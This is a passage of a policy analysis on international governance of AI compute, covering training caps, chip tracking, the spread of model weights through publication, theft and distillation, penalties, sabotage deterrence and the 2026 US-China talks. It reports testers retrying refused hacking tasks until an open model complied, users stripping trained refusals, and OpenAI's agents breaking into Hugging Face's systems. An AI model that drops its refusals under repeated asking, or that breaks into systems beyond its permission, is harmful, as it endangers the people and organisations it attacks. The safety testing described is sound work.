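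Officials could keep lowering the cap, as the draft treaty allows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a standing panel of experts that would lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date, but each cut would bring more companies and smaller clusters under it. The plan also assumes that members publish or report their improvements, since the panel cannot adjust for methods it doesn't know about.

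Better methods also make every leaked chip more useful. If efficiency triples each year, the 6,600 leaked chips in the earlier example could do four years from now what would take more than 500,000 chips today.

### Is the window closing?

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI builds on these trends to warn more broadly that governments may one day want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. He lists fifteen developments that could cause this, including untracked chips, better training methods, public dependence on AI, and a war between the United States and China. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in training methods, and another six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips into unknown hands.

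Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. He wants them to track existing chips, keep the production of new ones concentrated and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres. He thinks this would be a small burden now and would make a later halt possible.

Epoch AI finds that five American companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%. The amount everyone else owned still grew, because the total was growing much faster than the shares were changing. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI estimates, it multiplied by about eight over those seven quarters, and the amount outside the five companies grew about sixfold.

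Most of that compute belongs to other large companies whose data centres are fairly easy to find, so the sixfold growth overstates the danger. But a training limit is an absolute number of operations, so it becomes easier to break as the number of chips in unknown hands rises, whatever their share of the total.

How much opportunity remains to keep chips from states outside the agreement depends on the compute limit. A group that wanted to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP quickly would still need thousands of chips, and would have to buy them from a very concentrated industry. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, some of the opportunity may already be gone, because there are far more chips with no known owner than a group would need to exceed it. That number need not grow, since Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than old ones. But no one could withdraw a training method once it had been published.

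His advice may also have larger drawbacks than he suggests. If small buyers rent chips instead of owning them, most will rent from American companies, which would deepen the dependence that governments such as France's already want to escape. Renting would keep chips easy to count, but it could make those governments less willing to join an agreement that relies on the count.

### What a supplier would want in return

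So far the United States has mostly relied on pressure to get allied suppliers to limit their sales. As introduced in April 2026, the MATCH Act would have given allies 150 days to adopt controls on chip-making tools like the American ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). After that, the United States would have applied its own rules to foreign products containing American technology. The version now in the defence package would also have the United States negotiate with allies first and apply its own controls afterwards.

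The Biden administration's 2025 framework for AI exports also offered eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026. An ally that had counted on this access would have reason to ask that any future offer be written into a treaty.

The Netherlands stands to lose sales under export controls, because ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China could buy these machines only if the United States agreed. A limit on American AI training would not replace any of ASML's lost orders. The Dutch government would be more likely to ask for compensation, a say in which sales to allow, and a guarantee that Japanese and American toolmakers would face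 the same restrictions. Nuclear exporters wanted a similar guarantee from one another in the 1970s.

Makers of finished chips, by contrast, can often sell to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on renting could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would cost the company nothing overall because it had a large backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

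Limits on the leading powers could remove the excess demand that lets chipmakers refuse outside buyers without losing sales. Suppose a factory can make 100 chips, members of the agreement want 120, and outsiders want 10. The factory can turn the outsiders away and still sell everything. If a training cap cuts the members' demand to 85, refusing the outsiders means losing 10 sales. American restraint could therefore make enforcement more expensive for Taiwan and South Korea. The effect would be smaller if companies kept buying chips to run permitted models, as the draft treaty and Plan A both allow.

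A supplier's government might still see American restraint as a reward for enforcing the limits if it feared advanced AI more than lost sales, but it would then have a strong reason to enforce them anyway. The Netherlands controls the only source of an essential machine, whereas Malaysia is one host among many. In the earlier inequality, if Dutch refusal to sell raised the chance of success by 0.3 and the Dutch valued success at 100, they would gain 30 from enforcing, before any reward. If they thought the danger remote and valued success at only 10, they would gain 3 and would probably ask for purchase orders or money to make up the difference.

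## Whether model weights can be kept from spreading

Even if every chip supplier joined the agreement, someone could still copy a trained model to another country over the internet. Inspectors at a uranium plant can compare how much material went in with how much came out and notice if some is missing, but this method wouldn't work for a model because copying it leaves the original in place.

Model files are also small enough to move easily. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer gpt-oss-120B in eight minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored as compactly, would take a little over an hour. That larger model would fit in the memory of eight H100s, too few to require monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

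An outsider could get a strong model by downloading one its developer published, stealing one, training a copy on another model's answers, or building its own.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. It took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the world's leading model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to score higher than the older model, the lag was six months.

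The true gap is probably somewhat larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, adds that these comparisons use simple setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks the model matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag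 of six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI cautioned that the result did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

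A lag of a few months is very short by the standards of diplomacy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about two and a half years from the superpowers' identical drafts to its entry into force. If an AI treaty took as long and the lag stayed between four and seven months, anyone could download models as good as today's best closed ones about two years before the treaty took effect. Negotiators would have to write rules for models that did not yet exist, or persuade developers to stop publishing weights during the talks.

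No later rule could undo the release of a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. As AISI explains, a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, and users can often remove the refusals it trained into the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

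People already misuse such models. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Theft

Weights that a company keeps private can still be stolen. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Google found Chinese groups targeting private AI research and models at AI companies and at organisations that use AI in government, healthcare and the media. These attempts may not have succeeded, but a company whose weights had been copied might never find out.

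A long agreement would make this risk worse. Under the draft treaty, companies might have to guard their existing models for decades. Suppose five companies each hold a model worth stealing, and each has a 2% chance of losing a copy in any year. The chance that at least one copy escapes is about 10% in the first year and 87% over twenty years. Although a twenty-year-old model would be worthless in a normal market, it might still be among the strongest in the world under a successful cap.

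China would have a motive to steal model weights even as a member. If both countries stopped training, the United States would keep the stronger existing models, and China could remove that advantage with a stolen copy, without any forbidden training. Western officials quoted in Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* describe a Chinese effort to gather foreign technology on an unparalleled scale, with AI and chips now its main targets. However, a government that stole a model would have reason to guard its copy, so theft by a state would not necessarily make the weights widely available.

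### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, but the new model still learns some of the strong model's abilities. This saves the developer part of the work of discovering how to produce them.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained that three Chinese laboratories had put millions of questions to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American officials later accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.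 On 9 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distillation, as Moon (2026) reports in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The ministry's second argument doesn't fit well with its denial, but the ministry may well be right that American companies do the same. If so, distillation would be hard to ban, because both sides would have to give up something they find useful.

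Limits on training computation would do little to stop distillation. Suppose a group collects ten million answers from another model, each 1,000 tokens long. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training gpt-oss-120B on these answers would take at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the level at which the draft treaty requires permission, and sixteen H100s could do it in about five days. Whether the resulting model would be dangerous depends on how much ability it gains from the answers, which is hard to predict.

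The owner of the strong model can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting their queries and hiding the model's reasoning. But the draft agreements promise members like Malaysia access to permitted AI as a reward for joining. As more people get that access, it becomes harder to spot those collecting answers to train a copy.

### Building one independently

Chinese developers may also be catching up through their own research. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, but was trained with just over 1% of the computation. Distillation might explain part of the difference in computation, and better methods, better data and wasted effort in Grok 4's training might explain the rest, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

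A treaty that protected weights but ignored research would leave a gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study by Peter Barnett of the methods behind two well-known open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and no known technique could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need more chips to find out which ideas were worth using.

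The paper also considers keeping methods and training data secret. American law has a precedent in the "born secret" rule, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design from the moment someone produces it. If leading companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would have to rely on the open research community, which the paper estimates is perhaps several months behind those companies. But a method can be simple enough for an employee to carry in her head. According to the paper, secrecy would probably delay hidden projects at first, but it would not give governments lasting assurance that the projects had stopped.

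Criminal penalties might achieve more. The paper estimates, in what it calls a speculative figure, that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it by 90% to 99%, because most companies and researchers obey the law. The people involved probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough for governments to identify many of them.

That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so one leak of weights could start a new line of development. The paper's main defence is to prevent anyone from building such models, for example by capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. The test requirement is weak because, by the paper's own account, nobody can yet establish the most a model can do.

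### Export rules for software

Governments have some experience controlling code. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology. In 2013 it added an entry covering tools for creating and directing "intrusion software", programs that secretly enter a computer and take its data or change how it works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls this entry the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

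The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls on intrusion software are not an encouraging precedent. When the United States proposed its own version of them in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to warn colleagues abroad about flaws. The members added exemptions for that work in 2017, but the American rule came only in 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The arrangement also leaves each government to apply the controls itself, exempts software that is already public, and does not include China.

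The United States tried to control the spread of weights more directly in January 2025. The Biden administration's framework for AI exports required licences to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. The rule did not cover published weights. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, it would have covered Grok 4 but not OpenAI's GPT-5, which used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and scored higher. The United States dropped the whole framework before enforcing the rule, so it provides no evidence about whether licences can keep weights from spreading.

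On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order restricted use of the models even when nobody received their weights. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

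According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government appeared to fear that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the order on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

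The order shows how quickly a government can cut off access to a closed model. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late. But it also cut off customers in allied countries without warning, and no foreign government had a say in it.

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and "world-leading" language models might face limits too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. One Chinese safety researcher said that removing hacking material from training data is cheap and effective, but not perfect.

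### The case for publishing

Open weights offer companies privacy and stability. A hospital or bank can adapt the model to its work and run it on its own machines without sending data to the developer. The developer cannot later change or withdraw that copy. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same low prices would help a company test its own defences.

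Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Both men may be right about different users, since a software company can repair its systems much faster than a hospital can.

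For a state without a leading developer, the June order is probably the best argument for open weights. If Malaysia's ministries had relied on Fable 5, they would have lost it in an evening because of an American concern they knew almost nothing about. They could have kept using a downloaded model. This also creates an opportunity for the country that supplies the model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance.

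A ban on publication would therefore make the bargain less attractive to the states whose help it needs. Malaysia would give up its main protection against dependence, as well as the rent from its data centres. The leading powers could partly offset this by permitting publication of models below some level of danger, or by placing stronger models in data centres that members controlled, under terms that neither Washington nor Beijing could suspend alone. Placing models in members' data centres, however, would create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

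Most everyday benefits of AI do not require the strongest model. A hospital, for example, can probably summarise records with an already published model. Published models are harder to rely on for defence, because a defender needs a model about as good as the attacker's.

### What a treaty could still enforce

A treaty could not recall models people have already downloaded, but it could restrict how many copies someone runs by limiting their chips. Suppose a stolen model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for each word fragment. Sixteen H100s could then produce at most about 8,000 fragments a second, enough for 160 AI agents at fifty fragments a second each. Ten thousand agents would need about a thousand chips, and a million would need 100,000. Models that use only some of their weights at a time would need fewer chips.

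Satellites can reliably find a site with around 10,000 chips, so a state could not easily run millions of agents unnoticed, but a criminal gang could run a hundred without being detected. Small-scale use will probably require fewer chips over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Inspectors could also require monitored chips to run only models on an approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* compares this to the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. The requirement would not affect chips that inspectors had not found.

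Security at the leading developers is more promising because there are few of them. The slow outside connections that Scher and Thiergart propose for verification would also hinder theft. Sending a trillion-weight model over a one-megabit-per-second line would take about 46 days, while a text answer to a single customer would still arrive almost at once. A busy site would need a faster line, though, and an employee could still carry the weights out on a disk. The United States and China would also have to trust each other to guard their models, since a theft from a Chinese laboratory would harm the United States as much as a theft from an American one.

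Stopping the publication of new weights looks easiest. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few American companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, and the two leading powers would have authority over all of them. If chip controls worked, outsiders would struggle to replace these companies under a low training cap. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models of the past year took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ but far below Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶.

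A publication rule would also need little inspection, because anyone can see when a company posts its weights. A government might disguise a release as a leak, but that would also give the model to its enemies. Neither China nor the United States has such a rule yet. China's export limits are still a draft, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of strong models do not cover open ones. The two governments could agree to temporarily stop publication of the strongest models while still arguing about inspectors. Starting the halt a month earlier would keep roughly one more month of frontier progress from becoming permanently available.

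## Penalties for states and groups that break the rules

A company might still publish weights during such a halt, or a state might train above a cap, unless it expected to be punished. The bargain therefore needs penalties that violators fear, and most of the available penalties require other countries to take part.

### From lost access to air strikes

MIRI's essay on partial coalitions has the fullest list of penalties for AI. Members would withhold supervised compute and chips from outsiders, restrict the raw materials for making chips, and might impose sanctions and visa bans. If a state or group came close to building superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing, disabling or, in extreme cases, destroying its hardware. A state that left the agreement would still face these measures. The essay does not estimate what the measures would cost the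 countries that applied them.

The table adds penalties on third parties and puts the measures in order of severity.

| Penalty | Who has to cooperate | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access to supervised compute | Members whose data centres provide it | Rent from one customer |
| Denial of chips and cloud services | Chipmakers, toolmakers, data-centre hosts and customs services | Lost sales and the work of checking buyers |
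| Trade and financial sanctions | The violator's main trading partners and their banks | Lost exports and dearer imports, mostly for firms with no part in AI |
| Penalties on third parties that trade with the violator | A state whose market or currency others can't do without | Quarrels with countries that broke no law of their own |
| Sabotage | One state with capable hackers or spies | Possible retaliation, and methods that work less well once the victim has seen them |
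| Military force | One state able to reach the site, perhaps with neighbours' bases or airspace | Lives, and the risk of a wider war |

Cutting off cloud services takes effect immediately, but a chip embargo works only as the violator's existing chips wear out. Sanctions reach further because, as MIRI points out, most countries with many AI chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so the two together could threaten almost any of them. Penalties on third parties close some of the remaining ways to evade these measures. Washington could, for example, bar a bank in a neutral country from dollar payments if it financed chip purchases for a violator. The bank's government would not have to agree, but it would have a new reason to look for ways to trade without dollars.

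Sabotage and force require the fewest partners and carry the greatest risks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 article in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." If such attacks worked reliably and at little risk, the United States and China would need little help from Malaysia, so they would have little reason to offer to limit themselves in exchange. The bargain matters most for the milder penalties, which fail if too many suppliers stay out.

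### How many suppliers have to join

Suppose, for illustration, that a violator gains 100 from breaking the rules, that others detect it with probability 0.6, and that it would lose 200 if every supplier joined the penalty. If the loss is proportional to the share of suppliers that join, s, the violator expects to lose 0.6 × 200 × s. Breaking the rules stops paying when

120 × s > 100

so more than 83% of suppliers have to join. Even a full coalition can't raise the expected loss above 120. It would fail against a violator that gained more than that, or against this one if the chance of detection fell below 50%.

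| Change to the example | Share of suppliers needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 83% |
| Detection rises to 0.9 | More than 56% |
| Detection falls to 0.4 | Even 100% is too few |
| The gain rises to 130 | Even 100% is too few |
| Remaining suppliers sell more, so the loss grows only with s² | More than 91% |
| Detection also takes away the gain | More than 33% |

The last row shows why penalties that stop a project are more appealing than those that only make its owner poorer. A violator that loses its gain when caught has an expected gain of only 0.4 × 100 = 40, so a much smaller coalition can deter it.

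If suppliers are weighted by sales, any one of them with a sixth of the market can defeat the penalty in the original example by staying out. North Korea's recorded trade is almost entirely with China, so China's decision alone determines whether a trade penalty works. Concentration can also help enforcement, because Taiwan could impose most of a chip embargo by itself.

Even a modest effect of restraint could matter here. If a violator expected 80% of suppliers to join, it would expect to lose 96 and would go ahead. If limits on the leading powers raised that share to 90%, it would expect to lose 108 and would stop. But the same ten-point increase would not change its decision if only half the suppliers had initially been willing to join.

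### When the violator has a veto

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and what happened when members broke the rules. Some violations went unnoticed for years. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, yet from 1973 its secret Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. The convention has no inspectors, and the programme came to light only after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Similarly, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

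Other violators faced weak penalties. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The OPCW could recommend sanctions or take the case to the UN Security Council, but Russia used its veto there to protect Syria.

Russia also halted inspections under New START in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance the following January and later cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty had only two members and its commission decided by consensus, so the United States could do little beyond withholding its own cooperation. Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. The other members have no procedure for expelling it, so some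 have coordinated controls outside the group.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that enforcement is difficult and may have to rely on other bodies or on individual governments. The arrangements they studied dealt poorly with violators that were powerful or had a powerful ally. Their cases can't show how many governments obeyed because they feared a penalty, the same selection effect that Miller found in studies of nuclear sanctions.

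An AI agreement would face this problem from the start. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto penalties against itself or against a state it wanted to protect. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives both countries the same power in its own council, so if either broke the limits, others could penalize it only through measures that don't require a council vote.

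The OPCW's rules suggest a partial remedy. Its 41-member Executive Council normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and Russia has lost its seat there in an election. Any OPCW member state can request a short-notice inspection of another. The target can't refuse, and the council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. Under similar rules, Malaysia could have inspectors sent to a suspicious American data centre without American consent. It would then have better reason to believe that the leaders were showing restraint, but it still couldn't make the Security Council punish a breach.

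### Groups and the countries that host them

Other governments can't punish a criminal gang by blocking its exports or suspending it from an international organisation. They usually have to act through the country where it operates, and the Security Council already requires countries to act against such groups where other weapons are involved.

President George W. Bush called for what became Resolution 1540 in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members then debated an American draft among themselves for months before opening the discussion to others. The Council passed the resolution on 28 April 2004. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that existing weapons treaties were a patchwork with different members, and that private manufacturers,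 shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying weapons-related goods and knowledge.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids all states from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or moving these weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties.

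A similar resolution for AI could require every government to outlaw hidden groups of chips and private training runs above a cap. If a gang then trained a forbidden model in a rented Malaysian data centre, other states could ask whether Malaysia had banned such work and tried to stop it. Sanctions on Malaysia for failing to stop the gang would mostly hurt people unconnected to it, and would be the wrong response if the government had tried but lacked trained investigators.

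Resolution 1540 fits poorly with the linkage hypothesis. The nuclear powers created a worldwide duty to act against proliferation without including any new reductions of their own. The text only encourages states to carry out the disarmament treaties they have already joined. But passing a law is much easier than enforcing it, and restraint by the nuclear powers might still affect how hard governments try to enforce it.

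The Council has not come close to such a step on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a four-country statement that allows for future Council work on AI but contains no claim to govern the technology.

Governments can also act against individuals. MIRI wants researchers who do banned work to risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a hostile state to hire. Researchers who never leave a country that shelters them have less to fear from arrest, so the offer of other work may do more to keep them from moving there.

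### Penalties after the weights have spread

Penalties for publishing model weights can prevent a release only by deterring the developer, because punishment afterward doesn't recover the copies. Seizing smuggled chips, by contrast, ends the violation.

Penalties may work well against a large company, which has customers and property to lose. They are much less likely to work against an employee who posts stolen weights anonymously. If the chance of identifying the employee is 5% and the gain is 100, the penalty must exceed 2,000 to outweigh the gain. Better security at the laboratory would probably be cheaper.

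Governments also have to hold back some penalties. If a country loses all access to chips and trade after one leak, it has little more to lose from allowing another. A penalty that coalition members lift when the country improves its security would give it a reason to protect its remaining weights.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without a coalition, and before a dangerous system is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a deterrence scheme around such sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to disable a rival's project if the rival made a bid for dominance through AI. The attacks could range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists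 and other rogue actors, and for keeping the United States competitive.

Under the deterrence strategy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), neither leading power would have to negotiate a reduction. Each would hold back from the most dangerous work because it expected the other to wreck any such project. Hendrycks and Khoja identify that work as fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. They say a minimal version of the strategy needs no new treaty, though more stable versions would include verification.

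Deterrence is hard if the only penalty is losing the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme just as surely as one whose rival destroys it. In the earlier example, a violator that loses only its gain when caught still expects to gain 40 by trying. It would stop only if the attempt itself meant a loss of more than 40, or if the attacker threatened something beyond the project.

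In practice, sabotage may only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. In tabletop exercises that the critique describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued, only more slowly. The rewards could also be far greater than 100. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept heavy losses to get it. A threat large enough to stop that government would probably have to reach beyond AI, with a much higher risk of war.

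The two halves of the strategy also conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let a rival state watch and sabotage the project. Better protection for weights would often make sabotage harder too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert attacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

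A rival would also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. A rival that only counted chips could also miss important progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less money and hardware than its American rivals.

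Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without their scheme. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could hand over its research to AI systems gradually and in private. Their first reply is stronger, but it defends MAIM only in comparison with an unrestricted race. An agreed cap would slow the race itself.

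Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its society and data centres harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress. However, Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing some AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for treaty inspectors to count chips.

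Threats of sabotage might work better if they came earlier. *Refining MAIM* suggests attaching them to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor than the abilities of a new model. An AI treaty would count the same things. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such a treaty, because a state is unlikely to accept a halt unless it can detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage could also help hold the United States and China to limits that the Security Council could not enforce against them. A Malaysian data centre that rented machines to the wrong customer might become a target.

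## Whether governments want this bargain

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and other states debated it at the United Nations and the G20. Neither leading power has publicly offered to limit what AI it may train, and most other states have been asking for something other than such limits.

### The talks of 2026

At the first summit, in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan that sounds like half of the bargain. AsiaOne reports that he said on 14 May the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's model Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in software that banks and other companies relied on, and officials feared what criminals or terrorists might do with the model. Bessent also said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He wanted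 to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

Each side told its own public that the other had come to the talks out of weakness. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, and according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race.

Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes the September talks as the first official talks devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an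 AI incident alert system to China*, notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could trade for Chinese limits on AI. The same officials were bargaining over tariffs and farm goods, so they had no general objection to trading concessions.

On 25 September, at the end of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. Neither quoted passage mentions non-state actors. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"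 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would call for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

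Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should keep AI "under human control". A Czech report, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, says that China named no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would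 monitor the new understanding.

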